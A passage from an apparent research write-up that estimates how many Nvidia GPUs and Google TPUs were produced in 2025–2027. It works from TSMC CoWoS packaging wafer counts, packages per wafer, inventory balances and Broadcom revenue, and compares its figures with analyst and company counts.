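The mix of shipments gives one estimate of Hopper's share of Nvidia's wafers. TrendForce's *Blackwell to Account for Over 80% of NVIDIA's High-End GPU Shipments* (2025) puts Blackwell at 80% or more of the year's high-end GPUs. For every 100 GPUs, 80 Blackwells take 6.3 wafers, at 14 packages per wafer and a 90% yield, and 20 Hoppers take 0.8, at 27 packages per wafer and a 97% yield. Hopper would then account for about 11% of Nvidia's wafers, or 40,000.

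That is probably too few, because it leaves out Hoppers that TSMC packaged but Nvidia couldn't ship. TSMC packaged roughly a million of these in 2025, as explained below, using about 37,000 wafers. Including them raises Hopper's share to about 20%.

Two forecasts from the time predicted a faster decline for Hopper than actually occurred. *TSMC CoWoS Order Cut Rumors Resurface*, a forum post by XYang2023, relayed a prediction by the Japanese bank Nomura that Nvidia would cut its CoWoS-S orders by as much as 80%. Nvidia used roughly 147,000 CoWoS-S wafers in 2024. If Nomura meant a cut from that level, 29,000 wafers would have remained, enough for about 770,000 Hoppers, which is fewer than the unsold Hoppers alone. TrendForce relayed a report that Nvidia would complete the move from Hopper to Blackwell by mid-2025 at the latest. But sales of the H100 and H200 rose in the quarter after April,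 according to Epoch AI.

A Hopper share of 15% lies about midway between 11% and 20%, and all three cases below use it.

### The result

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's wafers | 360,000 | 370,000 | 406,000 |
| Hopper wafers | 54,000 | 55,500 | 60,900 |
| Hoppers per wafer × yield | 27 × 95% | 27 × 97% | 29 × 99% |
| Hopper GPUs | 1.39 million | 1.45 million | 1.75 million |
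| Blackwell wafers | 306,000 | 314,500 | 345,100 |
| Blackwells per wafer × yield | 13 × 85% | 14 × 90% | 15 × 95% |
| Blackwell GPUs | 3.38 million | 3.96 million | 4.92 million |
| All GPUs | 4.8 million | 5.4 million | 6.7 million |

The high figure of 15 Blackwells per wafer is roughly what Epoch AI's cost estimates imply. Epoch AI prices a CoWoS-L wafer at $17,000, and its *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts packaging at $1,100 per GPU. The low figure of 13 allows for a slightly larger interposer.

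Every input would have to be wrong in the same direction to reach either end of the range, so the true number is probably closer to the middle. If the usual figure of 14 Blackwells per wafer already excludes failed packages, the central estimate rises to 4.4 million Blackwells and 5.9 million GPUs in total.

As in the earlier comparison of H200s and B300s, the split between generations affects the number of chips more than their total computing power. Moving 10,000 wafers from Blackwell to Hopper adds 136,000 GPUs but slightly lowers total computing power.

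### Dating the chips

The 5.4 million GPUs are those that TSMC started packaging in 2025 and that worked once packaged. Nvidia shipped some of them in 2026, and some of the GPUs it shipped in early 2025 had entered packaging in 2024.

Epoch AI assumes that a GPU enters packaging about eight weeks before Nvidia ships it, with a range of six to ten weeks. It dates each GPU from its entry to the line, because a package takes up capacity while TSMC is working on it, not only when it comes out. If Nvidia ships evenly over a 13-week quarter, the GPUs that leave in the first eight weeks entered packaging in the previous quarter. These make up 62% of the quarter's shipments, which is close to the two-thirds that Epoch AI uses:

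packaging in a quarter = ⅓ of that quarter's shipments + ⅔ of the next quarter's

Over a full year, most of the terms add up to whole quarters. Packaging in 2025 covers a third of the shipments from the first quarter of 2025, all of those from the next three quarters, and two-thirds of those from the first quarter of 2026.

When production is growing, this makes the number of chips packaged in a given year larger than that year's shipments. For Amazon's Trainium2, Epoch AI's figures are 210,000, 250,000, 290,000 and 335,000 chips for the four quarters of 2025, and it projects 390,000 for the first quarter of 2026. Shipments in 2025 therefore total 1.085 million, while the number of chips packaged is 1.205 million, or 11% more.

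Logic dies have to be ready before packaging. Epoch AI assumes a ten-week lag, which puts 10/13 of the logic wafers in the previous quarter. It assigns HBM to the same weeks as packaging, although Nvidia may have bought the memory earlier.

The two-thirds rule assumes that Nvidia ships a GPU as soon as it is ready. In 2025 it could not always do that.

### GPUs that Nvidia could not sell

After the export restrictions of April 2025, Nvidia wrote down its blocked H20s by $1.9 billion. Companies record inventory at what it cost to make, so Epoch AI divided the write-down by the H20's production cost and got 600,000–700,000 GPUs, matching the range in other reports. Dividing by the selling price of roughly $11,000 would give only about 170,000.

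Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia had already sold most of its earlier H20s, since sales had been running at about 350,000 a quarter. It therefore estimates that the blocked H20s were completed between December 2024 and April 2025, with the largest share in March. If packaging takes eight weeks, about 47% of them used CoWoS capacity in late 2024 and 53% in early 2025. The middle of the range is 650,000 blocked H20s, so about 345,000 of them used 2025 capacity. Any that Amkor packaged did not use TSMC's CoWoS wafers.

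Nvidia also had 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025). About 100,000 of these were GH200s, which combine a Hopper GPU with an Nvidia CPU. The United States had just allowed sales of the H200 to China, but the Chinese government had not yet approved any shipments.

It isn't publicly known when TSMC packaged these H200s. Epoch AI assumes that 15% were complete in the first quarter of 2025, 22% in the second, 45% in the third and 18% in the fourth. It reasons that Nvidia wouldn't have held finished GPUs for most of a year, but that Blackwell would have taken over most of the production capacity by the fourth quarter. Under the two-thirds rule, this means 630,000 of the 700,000 H200s went into packaging in 2025.

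Adding the 345,000 H20s gives about 975,000 Hoppers packaged in 2025 that Nvidia did not sell that year, two-thirds of the 1.45 million Hoppers in the central case. Treating packaged Hoppers as sold would have made a Hopper estimate for 2025 badly wrong, but an estimate for all Nvidia GPUs only about 22% too high.

Chips left in stock from one year can also distort the estimate for the next. According to Reuters, Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026. The 700,000 in stock could fill part of that order without using any packaging wafers in 2026. The remaining 1.3 million would need about 50,000 wafers.

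### Stock on the balance sheet

Nvidia also holds Blackwells that it has not yet sold, mostly because it is still making them or has only just finished. Its accounts for late January 2026 divide inventory into three groups:

| Inventory | Value | What Epoch AI assumes it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | For GPUs, mainly HBM waiting for packaging |
| Work in process | $8.8 billion | Logic dies, and packages still in assembly or testing |
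| Finished goods | $8.8 billion | Complete products |

To convert each balance from dollars to GPUs, Epoch AI multiplies it by 70–80%, the GPU share of Nvidia's revenue, and divides by the cost of making each GPU. For finished goods, it also subtracts $2.45 billion for the H200s already counted.

Dividing about $4.8 billion by an average production cost of about $7,500 per chip gives roughly 0.6 million finished Blackwells. The $4.8 billion is 75% of the $6.35 billion left after the H200s. For the average cost, Epoch AI assumes three B300s for every B200 in this stock. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make, including $2,900 for its 192 GB of memory, and the extra memory in a B300 would raise the cost to around $7,850.

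Work in process is harder to convert because some of it is logic dies that have not reached packaging and so have used no CoWoS capacity. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the unfinished GPUs (range 55–82%) have entered packaging, based on how long each stage takes.

Using 75% of the $8.8 billion gives about 0.8 million Blackwells in packaging or later steps. Replacing the 70% assumption with 50%, as in Epoch AI's earlier version, still gives nearly 0.8 million, because a die waiting for packaging costs less than $1,000 and adds little to the total value. This assumption matters much more for logic wafers.

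This number agrees well with the central case. If Nvidia's Blackwell wafers grew in line with TSMC's capacity, TSMC would have been packaging about 34,000 of them a month by December. Eight weeks at that rate produces 0.79 million working GPUs. The balance sheet is independent of the wafer estimate, so the agreement is some support for it, although the GPU costs are uncertain.

### Comparison with Nvidia's own count

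In October 2025, Huang counted 4 million Hoppers and 6 million Blackwell dies, which make 3 million Blackwell packages at two dies each. He also expected 20 million units of Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025). If those units are also dies, they make 10 million packages, which is two and a half times the Hopper total rather than five times.

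In March 2025 Manufacturing Dive, citing Huang's slides, reported that Nvidia had already sold more than 3.6 million Blackwells that year to the four largest US cloud companies. These must have been orders, since Nvidia had shipped only 3 million Blackwells to all its customers by October. Huang was probably counting dies then as well, and 3.6 million dies would be 1.8 million GPUs.

To compare the central case with the October total, a forecaster has to count the same GPUs. Those shipped by the end of October had entered packaging by early September. The calculation has three steps:

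1. Start with the Blackwells packaged in 2024. Weng's 32,000 CoWoS-L wafers would make about 0.4 million, while Epoch AI's figures imply about 0.55 million. A middle value is 0.5 million.
2. Add those packaged from January to early September 2025. TSMC had about 60% of its 2025 capacity in those months, so the central case gives 60% of 3.96 million, or 2.4 million.
3. Subtract finished Blackwells still in stock. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia added only 15% of its January stock before the last fiscal quarter, so this is about 0.1 million.

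The result is 2.8 million. Repeating the steps with the low and high cases gives a range to set beside the other two estimates:

| Blackwell GPUs shipped through October 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's announcement | 3.0 million |
| Epoch AI, from revenue | 2.54 million |
| From packaging, low | 2.3 million |
| From packaging, central | 2.8 million |
| From packaging, high | 3.4 million |

The packaging estimate is within 10% of Nvidia's number, which is good for a method with so many uncertain inputs. But it can't show whether Nvidia's number or Epoch AI's lower one is right. Blackwell's share of Nvidia's wafers must have risen during the year, so less of the packaging came before September. If 55% of the year's Blackwell wafers came before September instead of 60%, the estimate falls to about 2.6 million. Changing the packaging time by two weeks moves it by about another 0.17 million.

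Nvidia's own count deserves more weight than either estimate, because Nvidia knows how many GPUs it has shipped. Epoch AI offers several explanations for its shortfall of about 15%. It may have assumed Blackwell prices that were too high, or ignored sales of cheaper versions. It may also have credited some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, since its Hopper estimate of 4.3 million is above Nvidia's 4 million.

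That last explanation can account for only part of the gap. The extra 0.3 million Hoppers represent about $8 billion of revenue at Epoch AI's prices, enough for about 0.2 million Blackwells. Moving that revenue to Blackwell would bring the Blackwell total to roughly 2.75 million, still short of 3 million.

The Hopper total is less useful for checking packaging estimates. It covers three years of sales and excludes China, so an estimate would need Nvidia's wafer count for each year and a way to remove the H20 and the earlier versions made for China.

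### From sales back to wafers

Epoch AI worked backward from sales to estimate 187,000 wafers for Nvidia in 2024 and about 377,000 for 2025. These figures include the GPUs Nvidia sold, those in inventory, and those blocked by export rules.

JP Morgan's estimate for 2024 was 192,000, less than 3% higher. For 2025, Epoch AI's result is within 2% of Kuo's 370,000.

The unsold GPUs make a large difference to this result. On the rough numbers above, the 975,000 Hoppers used 37,000 wafers, and the 1.4 million Blackwells in finished goods or in assembly used about 110,000. Together, these wafers make up close to 40% of Epoch AI's total for 2025. A forecaster who converted only recorded sales into wafers would have produced an estimate far below Kuo's.

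A smaller problem is that Nvidia's fiscal year ends almost four weeks after the calendar year, so the January inventory includes GPUs that entered packaging in 2026. Epoch AI counts them as 2025 production and acknowledges that this may overstate fourth-quarter production. If Epoch AI's sales for the quarter stop at the end of December, the error may be partly offset, because neither the sales nor the inventory would include GPUs that Nvidia sold in January, most of which had entered packaging in 2025.

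Epoch AI treats AMD differently because it can estimate AMD's shipments for the first quarter of 2026 directly. Those shipments include most of the GPUs that were unfinished in December, so adding these GPUs separately would count them twice. Epoch AI adds only the finished GPUs that AMD had not sold by late March and some HBM that AMD had bought in advance.

Export restrictions also led AMD to write down $800 million of MI308X accelerators in the second quarter of 2025, which it had made for China. Later that year it received export licenses, sold some of the chips and reversed $360 million of the write-down. Epoch AI counts the whole batch once, as production from late 2024 and early 2025, and leaves the later sales out of its normal shipment calculation.

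The results for AMD are again close to JP Morgan's, with 49,000 wafers against 45,000 in 2024 and a similar gap in 2025. The match is less convincing here because AMD's inventory also includes server CPUs, and Epoch AI estimates that accelerators make up between 15% and 70% of it. AMD held $2.5 billion in finished goods in March, so accelerators could account for between $375 million and $1.75 billion of that.

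### Are the two sides independent?

Epoch AI describes the analysts' figures as independent and presents the comparison partly as a test of its own sales estimates. If an analyst learned the number of wafers from TSMC's suppliers and Epoch AI worked it out from Nvidia's revenue, agreement between the two figures would be strong evidence for both.

An analyst can calculate a wafer forecast from the number of chips a company is likely to sell. In that case, multiplying the wafers by packages per wafer just gives back the analyst's sales forecast. Banks often publish wafer and chip forecasts together. According to SemiMedia, a July 2025 Morgan Stanley note forecast both 595,000 wafers and 5.4 million chips for Nvidia in 2026.

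A JP Morgan note from January 2026 shows signs of both approaches. According to Deep News' *JPMorgan Raises TPU Forecast Again on CoWoS Capacity Support* (2026), the bank raised Broadcom's wafer allocation to meet demand for Google's TPUs. It seems to have worked out those wafers from the number of chips, although the headline gives extra packaging capacity as the reason for forecasting more chips. For Nvidia, the bank kept the 2026 allocation at 700,000 wafers while lowering its Rubin forecast and raising its forecast for the GB300, a product built around the B300. Here the bank seems more likely to have fixed the number of wafers first and then divided them among products.

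JP Morgan does not publish its method, so outsiders can't tell how it reached 192,000 for Nvidia in 2024. Kuo says his number came from an industry survey, but not whom he asked. His estimate has the advantage that he published it in March 2025, before Nvidia had reported most of the revenue that Epoch AI later used. He can't have calculated it from those reported sales, though he could have used expected sales.

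Two estimates can agree and still be wrong if they share an assumption. Suppose a bank expects Nvidia to sell 4 million Blackwells and assumes 12.6 working GPUs per wafer, which gives about 317,000 wafers. If Epoch AI also found 4 million sales and used the same 12.6, it would get the same result. But if a wafer really produced only 11 working GPUs, TSMC would have used about 364,000 wafers, and both estimates would be about 13% too low.

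Nvidia's announcement of 3 million Blackwells is a better test of the estimate than any analyst's wafer count, because it counts GPUs and doesn't depend on a guess about packages per wafer. Nvidia also reports its inventory balances, though converting them into GPUs takes several assumptions. Both sets of figures fit the central case fairly well and make UBS's 485,000 wafers look too high.

### A forecast from November 2024

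In November 2024, a writer on an online forum forecast that Nvidia would sell about 2 million Hoppers and 5 million Blackwells in 2025. The writer took an existing estimate of 6.5–7 million GPUs and split it between the two based on the expected proportions of CoWoS-S and CoWoS-L and how fast Blackwell production was likely to grow.

The forecast was close on Blackwell's share of the GPUs, at 71% compared with 73% in the central case. Its total of 7 million GPUs was too high. That is 29% more than the central case's 5.4 million, which itself includes many Hoppers that Nvidia didn't sell. Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwells by October, counting those from late 2024. Two more months at the central case's rate would add about 0.8 million, so Nvidia probably ended the year well short of the 5 million Blackwells in the forecast.

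Professional analysts made much the same mistake. TweakTown's *NVIDIA expected to ship 5.2M Blackwell GPUs in 2025* (2025) reported a JP Morgan forecast of 5.2 million. At 14 per wafer, they would need about 371,000 wafers, which is Kuo's whole allocation for Nvidia and leaves none for failed packages or Hoppers.

In hindsight, a capacity check also narrowly rules out the forum forecast. At the central yields, the forecast would have required about 473,000 wafers. The other three large designers used about 183,000, which brings the total to 656,000, but TSMC had only about 645,000. The forecast would have passed the same check in November 2024. A report the month before had put TSMC's capacity for 2025 at 80,000 wafers a month, and interpolating to that level by December 2025 gives about 705,000 for the year.

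## Why a packaging share does not give Google's TPU output

Other companies have placed the CoWoS wafer orders for Google's TPUs, and the chips change size from one version to the next. Google also has not announced how many TPUs it has shipped, so there is no official total to check an estimate against. Nvidia, by contrast, books CoWoS wafers in its own name and has announced how many GPUs it shipped.

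### Broadcom's wafers include other chips

Broadcom has been Google's main design partner. According to Epoch AI, Google decides the TPU's overall architecture, while Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Analysts therefore list TPU wafers under Broadcom, along with the wafers for Broadcom's other chips.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* compares its own TPU estimates with JP Morgan's estimates for Broadcom:

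| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's wafers, JP Morgan | 70,000 | 96,000 |
| TPU wafers, Epoch AI | 51,000 | 81,000 |
| Difference | 19,000 | 15,000 |
| Overestimate from treating all Broadcom wafers as TPU wafers | 37% | 19% |

Epoch AI suggests that JP Morgan's figures may include other custom chips, such as Meta's, but that probably explains only part of the difference. Meta spent about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024, roughly 12% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue. If Meta's chips used wafers in proportion to that spending, they took about 8,000 of JP Morgan's 70,000, and the remainder is still 11,000 more than Epoch AI's TPU figure. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates that Google accounts for around 90% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue. Taking 90% of JP Morgan's 96,000 wafers gives about 86,000, which is 5,000 more than Epoch AI's TPU figure for that year.

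Switch chips could account for some of the rest. Epoch AI's figures may also be too low, because it doesn't model TPU inventory. Google's manufacturing partners hold the unfinished TPUs, which never appear on Google's balance sheet, so the inventory check that worked for Nvidia can't be done for Google. Nobody outside JP Morgan can say how much each explanation contributes.

Broadcom's list of products is longer now. An unnamed US bank says Broadcom has booked 365,000 CoWoS-S wafers, apparently for 2027, according to UDN's *外資：台積電及聯發科訂單報佳音 CPU 開始大量消耗2.5D先進封裝產能*. The bank says the wafers are for the TPU v7, one version of the TPU v8, Tomahawk switch chips and some smaller custom chips.

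On a 2026 earnings call, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the company was delivering an inference chip called Jalapeño to OpenAI and would produce Meta's MTIA accelerator, UDN reported. He expected OpenAI to become Broadcom's second-largest custom-chip customer in 2027, ahead of Google. The bank's list doesn't name OpenAI's chip, which may be one of the "smaller" ones or may use a separate booking. If both JP Morgan and Epoch AI are right, TPUs accounted for about 84% of Broadcom's wafers in 2025, but assuming the same share for 2027 would be risky.

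Dividing Broadcom's wafers by customer and counting only Google's purchases would leave out the TPUs shipped to Anthropic. Tan expected Anthropic to replace Google as Broadcom's largest custom-chip customer, and he said Broadcom was shipping it Ironwoods, Google's name for the TPU v7. These chips belong in an estimate of TPU production, though perhaps not in an estimate of the computing power Google owns.

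### MediaTek's share of TPU production

With the eighth generation of TPUs, a forecaster can no longer assume that Broadcom's total includes all the TPU wafers. Google introduced two versions in April 2026, the v8t for training AI models and the v8i for running them (inference). Broadcom is the partner for the v8i, but the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek is the partner for the v8t.

MediaTek has a smaller role than Broadcom traditionally had. According to the research firm Counterpoint, cited in ServerNews' *Заказы Google помогут MediaTek резко усилить позиции на рынке ИИ ASIC*, Google designs the v8t's compute die and buys the HBM itself, while MediaTek supplies the input/output die. Counterpoint says memory costs were the main reason for the arrangement. Broadcom adds 15–20% to the price when it buys the HBM for a TPU.

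Analysts expect about 3.6 million v8t chips and 5.5 million v8i chips in 2027, with MediaTek handling 40% of them, according to UDN's *Google TPU v8放量倒數！台廠供應鏈迎新一波 AI 商機*. Ming-Chi Kuo estimates MediaTek's share of all TPUs that year at 45–50%, according to UDN's *Google壯大搶輝達地盤 TPU出貨看到2029年 聯發科、博通受惠*. Counting only Broadcom's wafers would therefore miss 40–50% of the TPUs.

The chips' code names can also cause mistakes. The US bank uses Zebrafish for MediaTek's chip and Sunfish for Broadcom's, while ServerNews reverses them. The bank is probably right, because its forecast of 3.6 million Zebrafish matches the other forecast for the v8t.

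The company that orders the wafers may change again. UDN's *Google TPU需求增 2028年上看1,500萬顆 聯發科、英業達等受惠* leaves open the possibility that Google will order TPU v9 wafers directly from TSMC. If one analyst listed those wafers under Google and another under MediaTek, a forecaster combining their tables could count them twice.

### One wafer count, four TPU versions

Even if a forecaster knows exactly how many wafers carried TPUs, the number of chips still depends on the TPU version. The earlier estimates were about 30 packages per wafer for the v6e and 16 for the v7.

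A rough figure for the two older versions, the v5e and v5p, can be worked out from Epoch AI's other estimates. Google spent about $7.25 billion on TPUs in 2024, and those chips used about 51,000 wafers, so each wafer carried roughly $142,000 worth of TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Google paid about $2,700 for a v5e and $6,000 for a v5p. If a wafer of either version carried the same value, it held:

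v5e: $142,000 ÷ $2,700 = about 53 packages

v5p: $142,000 ÷ $6,000 = about 24 packages

The assumption of equal value is crude, since at Epoch AI's prices a wafer of v6es is worth about $123,000 and a wafer of v7s about $192,000. Using those values instead gives 46–71 packages for the v5e and 20–32 for the v5p. The higher count for the v5e is plausible, because it is a small, cheap inference chip, while the v5p is a training chip with much more memory.

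The table applies these ratios to the 81,000 wafers that Epoch AI estimates for 2025, as if Google had used all of them for one version. It does not account for packages that fail.

| Version | Packages per wafer | TPUs from 81,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| v5e | about 53 | 4.3 million |
| v5p | about 24 | 1.9 million |
| v6e | about 30 | 2.4 million |
| v7 | 16 | 1.3 million |

The highest chip count is more than three times the lowest. Total computing power varies less. The v7s would provide about 3.0 million H100-equivalents and the v6es about 2.3 million, even though there would be far fewer v7s.

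A forecaster could handle this if the mix changed slowly, as it usually does at Nvidia. Epoch AI believes that Google instead runs a line of inference chips and a line of training chips side by side, and that each line switches quickly from one version to the next. The v6e replaced the v5e in late 2024 with little overlap. By the rough ratios above, the number of inference chips per wafer fell from 53 to 30 almost at once.

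Google's product announcements are a poor guide to when it switches production to a new TPU. The v5e was in volume production several months before its preview in August 2023, and the v7 also entered production before its preview in November 2025. If 20,000 wafers went to the v7 in a quarter when a forecaster thought Google was still making the v6e, the forecaster would estimate 600,000 TPUs when the true number was 320,000.

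The average number of TPUs per wafer can change quickly. Epoch AI's estimate for the first quarter of 2026 was 310,000 v7s and 131,000 v6es. These would need about 19,400 and 4,400 wafers respectively, an average of between 18 and 19 TPUs per wafer, compared with 29 in 2025. Applying the 2025 average to the same wafers gives about 690,000 TPUs, 56% more than Epoch AI's total of 441,000.

Even that estimate depends on a guess about the production mix. Epoch AI says it relied heavily on conversations with TPU experts and analysts for the mix, because Google and the press give so little information. Its 90% range for the v6e runs from 29,000 to 229,000 chips.

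### Using Nvidia's ratio for TPUs

Nvidia's packages per wafer are easier to find than Google's, but using them for both companies would give a wrong estimate of Google's TPU output. The forecasts for 2027 show how large the error would be.

The US bank expects MediaTek's booking of 180,000 CoWoS-S wafers to produce about 3.6 million v8t chips:

3.6 million ÷ 180,000 = 20 chips per wafer

DIGITIMES forecasts 9.096 million Nvidia accelerators in 2027, and Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia's GPUs to use about 910,000 wafers, which works out to about 10 accelerators per wafer. At that ratio, MediaTek's wafers would produce only 1.8 million TPUs, half of the bank's forecast. The older Hopper ratio of 27 per wafer would give 4.9 million, 35% above it.

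On 1 December DIGITIMES cut its Nvidia forecast by 500,000 units because of new US export rules and customers' growing use of their own chips, according to UDN's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*. If the wafer forecast stayed the same, Nvidia's ratio would fall slightly further, to 9.4 accelerators per wafer.

The figure of 20 chips per wafer for the v8t may also be unreliable. Chan and colleagues used the same ratio for 2026, so the US bank may simply have multiplied MediaTek's booking by a standard assumption. If only 16 fit on a wafer, as with the v7, the booking yields 2.9 million chips.

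The wafer booking alone was not enough to estimate output either. The bank raised its earlier forecast of 2.5 million of these chips after finding that MediaTek had enough substrates because it had helped Google obtain more of the special glass cloth they contain.

Broadcom's half of the TPU forecast is harder to reconcile with its wafers. At 16 chips per wafer, 5.5 million v8i chips would need about 344,000 of Broadcom's 365,000 wafers, leaving only 21,000 for the v7, the switches and everything else. At 20 per wafer, the v8i would need 275,000, leaving a more plausible 90,000. Either the v8i takes up less space than the v7, or the two forecasts are based on different estimates of Broadcom's production.

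### Google's share of wafers and its share of chips

DIGITIMES expects Google to ship 8.009 million TPUs in 2027, or 30.9% of the world's high-end accelerators, according to udn. The world total includes Chinese chips that don't use TSMC's packaging. Google's share of the 22.3 million accelerators that DIGITIMES assigns to TSMC is about 36%.

Google's share of wafers is much smaller than its share of accelerators. Broadcom's and MediaTek's bookings total 545,000 wafers, which is 25% of the 2.165 million that DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to need. Assigning Google 25% of the 22.3 million accelerators would give an estimate of 5.6 million TPUs, 30% below DIGITIMES's forecast.

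The 25% is approximate because this comparison mixes two sources. Some of Broadcom's wafers carry switches and other companies' chips, so the share used for TPUs is probably lower still.

Taking both shares from DIGITIMES would be better, but its wafer figure is ambiguous. UDN reports that DIGITIMES expects the combined CoWoS demand of Broadcom and MediaTek to reach 393,000 wafers in 2027, close to the 400,000 that Nvidia will add. The 393,000 is worded as a total, but the comparison makes more sense if both numbers are increases over 2026, since Nvidia's total is far above 400,000.

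The two readings can be tested against DIGITIMES's chip forecasts. If 393,000 is the total, every wafer must yield 20.4 chips to produce 8.009 million TPUs, even if no packages fail and Broadcom uses no wafers for anything else. That is slightly more than the most optimistic figure for the v8t. If 15% of the wafers carried other products, each of the rest would have to hold 24 TPUs.

Now suppose 393,000 is the increase in wafers from 2026 to 2027. DIGITIMES expects TPU shipments to grow by 134% in 2027, which implies about 3.4 million in 2026. At 16 to 20 chips per wafer, those chips need 171,000–214,000 wafers. Adding 393,000 gives 564,000–607,000 for 2027, fairly close to the US bank's 545,000.

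| Reading of the 393,000 | Broadcom and MediaTek's wafers in 2027 | Share of 2.165 million |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 393,000 | 18% |
| Increase over 2026 | 564,000–607,000 | 26–28% |
| US bank's bookings, for comparison | 545,000 | 25% |

The 393,000 figure looks more likely to be an increase than a total, but its wording suggests a total, and the test relies on an uncertain number of packages per wafer. The two bookings are therefore safer to use. Under every reading, Google's share of wafers is well below its 36% share of chips.

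### TPU v9 and Intel's packaging

Some next-generation TPUs will not appear in the CoWoS count, because Google plans to package them with Intel's EMIB-T, which needs no CoWoS wafer. *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification* (Liu, August 2026) reported confirmation that a Google TPU would use Intel's process.

The first of these chips should arrive around the start of 2028, although the date is uncertain. MediaTek said in the summer that its second custom data-center chip would enter volume production on time in 2028 and that yields on Intel's process were already very good (DIGITIMES, *英特爾EMIB良率達標 聯發科第2代ASIC產品2028準時量產*, 2026). By October there were reports of a possible delay while Google revised the design (Liu, *MediaTek's Google TPU v9 faces potential delay over glass substrate yields*, 2026).

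The delay may not be long. EconoTimes' *MediaTek-Linked Google TPU v9 Project May Ship in First Quarter of 2028* (2026) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper's report of a first tape-out in January 2027 and shipments from early 2028. DIGITIMES forecasts the switch to EMIB-T for the first half of 2028. TrendForce thinks Google could begin using EMIB in 2027, according to UDN's *英特爾 EMIB-T 量產推進 業界看有利台積電先進製程放量*.

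A CoWoS count would miss the TPUs that Intel packages. UDN reports that Google asked TSMC for enough packaging for up to 15 million TPUs in 2028, but Nvidia had already reserved more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for the next three years. Google secured enough for more than 10 million chips and planned to have Intel package the remaining 2–3 million. If the total reaches 15 million, TSMC would package 12–13 million and Intel 2–3 million, or 13–20% of the total.

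Kuo's forecasts imply a similar share over a longer period. He expects Google to ship 30–33 million TPUs in 2028 and 2029 combined. OpenAI and Anthropic would take about 26 million of those as v8 chips, which leaves 4–7 million. If all the remaining chips are v9s packaged by Intel, the CoWoS count would miss 13–21% of production. Kuo expects Intel's limited early capacity to keep the v8 as the main TPU until 2029.

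The two accounts disagree about which TPUs TSMC will package. UDN's report describes the chips at TSMC as v9s, while Kuo expects every new TPU from the v9 onward to use EMIB-T. A forecaster needs to know which is right because the v8 and v9 may differ in size.

The label "v9" doesn't show whether a chip belongs in the CoWoS count either. Counterpoint calls MediaTek's Humufish chip "v8e" and Kuo calls it a v9, but both expect it to use EMIB-T. Broadcom may have a separate v9, which a Taiwanese broker expects to enter production late in the third quarter of 2027, according to UDN. The broker mentioned this chip while discussing how customers would divide TSMC's CoWoS capacity, so it may stay in the count.

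Counts of logic wafers will be a partial substitute for packaging data. TSMC is expected to make the v9's logic dies on its 2 nm process whoever packages them. A count of those wafers would therefore include the TPUs that Intel packages, provided the forecaster could separate TPU wafers from those for other 2 nm chips.

### Where the method still works

TPU wafer counts still have some value despite these problems. For 2025, the estimates agree quite well once analysts separate TPUs from Broadcom's other products. SemiWiki and Epoch AI both put TPUs at 13% of CoWoS demand. Global Semi Research, another source that Epoch AI cites, estimated about 80,000 wafers, and Epoch AI estimated 81,000.

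The match with SemiWiki is only partly independent, because Epoch AI takes much of its estimate of TSMC's total capacity from SemiWiki. The match still suggests that both sources attribute a similar number of wafers to TPUs, but it can't confirm the number of chips, which also depends on packages per wafer.

A forecaster can use a packaging share to set an upper limit on TPU output. Thirteen percent of 645,000 wafers is about 84,000, enough for about 2.5 million v6es, which made up most of the TPUs that year. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.35 million TPUs is below that limit, but an estimate of 4 million would be too high unless Google had been making a much smaller chip.

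The method works better for MediaTek's 2027 booking than for any part of Broadcom's total, because the bank assigns all 180,000 wafers to one TPU version, the v8t. At 16 to 20 packages per wafer and a yield of 95–99%, those wafers would produce between 2.7 and 3.6 million chips. That range is narrower than the one for Nvidia's GPUs in 2025, but output could be lower if memory or substrates run short.

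The same calculation for Broadcom gives a far wider range. If TPUs take between half of its 365,000 wafers and the 84% implied for 2025, and each wafer holds 16 to 20 TPUs, the total is 2.9 to 6.1 million TPUs before subtracting packaging failures. Knowing which wafers carry TPUs would improve the estimate more than knowing the exact yield.

The type of CoWoS may help with that. The US bank lists both partners' TPU wafers as CoWoS-S, while TrendForce expects Amazon and Microsoft to join Nvidia and AMD on CoWoS-L in 2027. DIGITIMES forecasts a similar division. It expects 85.8% of the world's accelerators to use TSMC's packaging and 54.6% to use CoWoS-L, which leaves 31.2% for TSMC's other processes, close to Google's 30.9% share of accelerators.

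If that match isn't a coincidence, nearly every AI accelerator on TSMC's CoWoS-S lines in 2027 will be a TPU. A forecaster could then estimate TPU output by subtracting switches and other products from TSMC's CoWoS-S output, without working out which partner ordered each wafer. This method would miss any TPUs that Intel packages, and it would fail if Google moved a later version to CoWoS-L.

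## Counting custom chips by revenue, disclosures and data centers

A forecaster can count TPUs without wafer data by dividing Google's TPU spending by the price per chip. Google publishes neither number, but Broadcom reports its AI chip revenue every quarter, and Epoch AI starts from that figure.

### From Broadcom's revenue to a number of TPUs

Broadcom's AI chip revenue was almost exactly $20 billion in fiscal 2025, which ended in early November. Some of that came from networking chips. Broadcom has put custom accelerators at roughly 65–70% of the total, and at 65% they would have brought in $13 billion.

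Epoch AI then estimated Google's share of the $13 billion. For 2024, it subtracted Meta's disclosed spending, which left $7–7.5 billion for Google. For 2025, it used rougher methods. Google's capital spending rose by about 75% that year, and TPU spending would have reached $12–13 billion if it grew at the same rate. Assuming a Google share of 90% gives about $12 billion, and other analysts estimate $11–13 billion. The top of these ranges is hard to believe, because it would leave nothing for Meta or anyone else.

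To get a price, Epoch AI first estimates what each TPU costs Broadcom. It adds up the logic die, the HBM, CoWoS packaging and the remaining hardware, such as power delivery and the circuit board. It then allows for Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs:

price = cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

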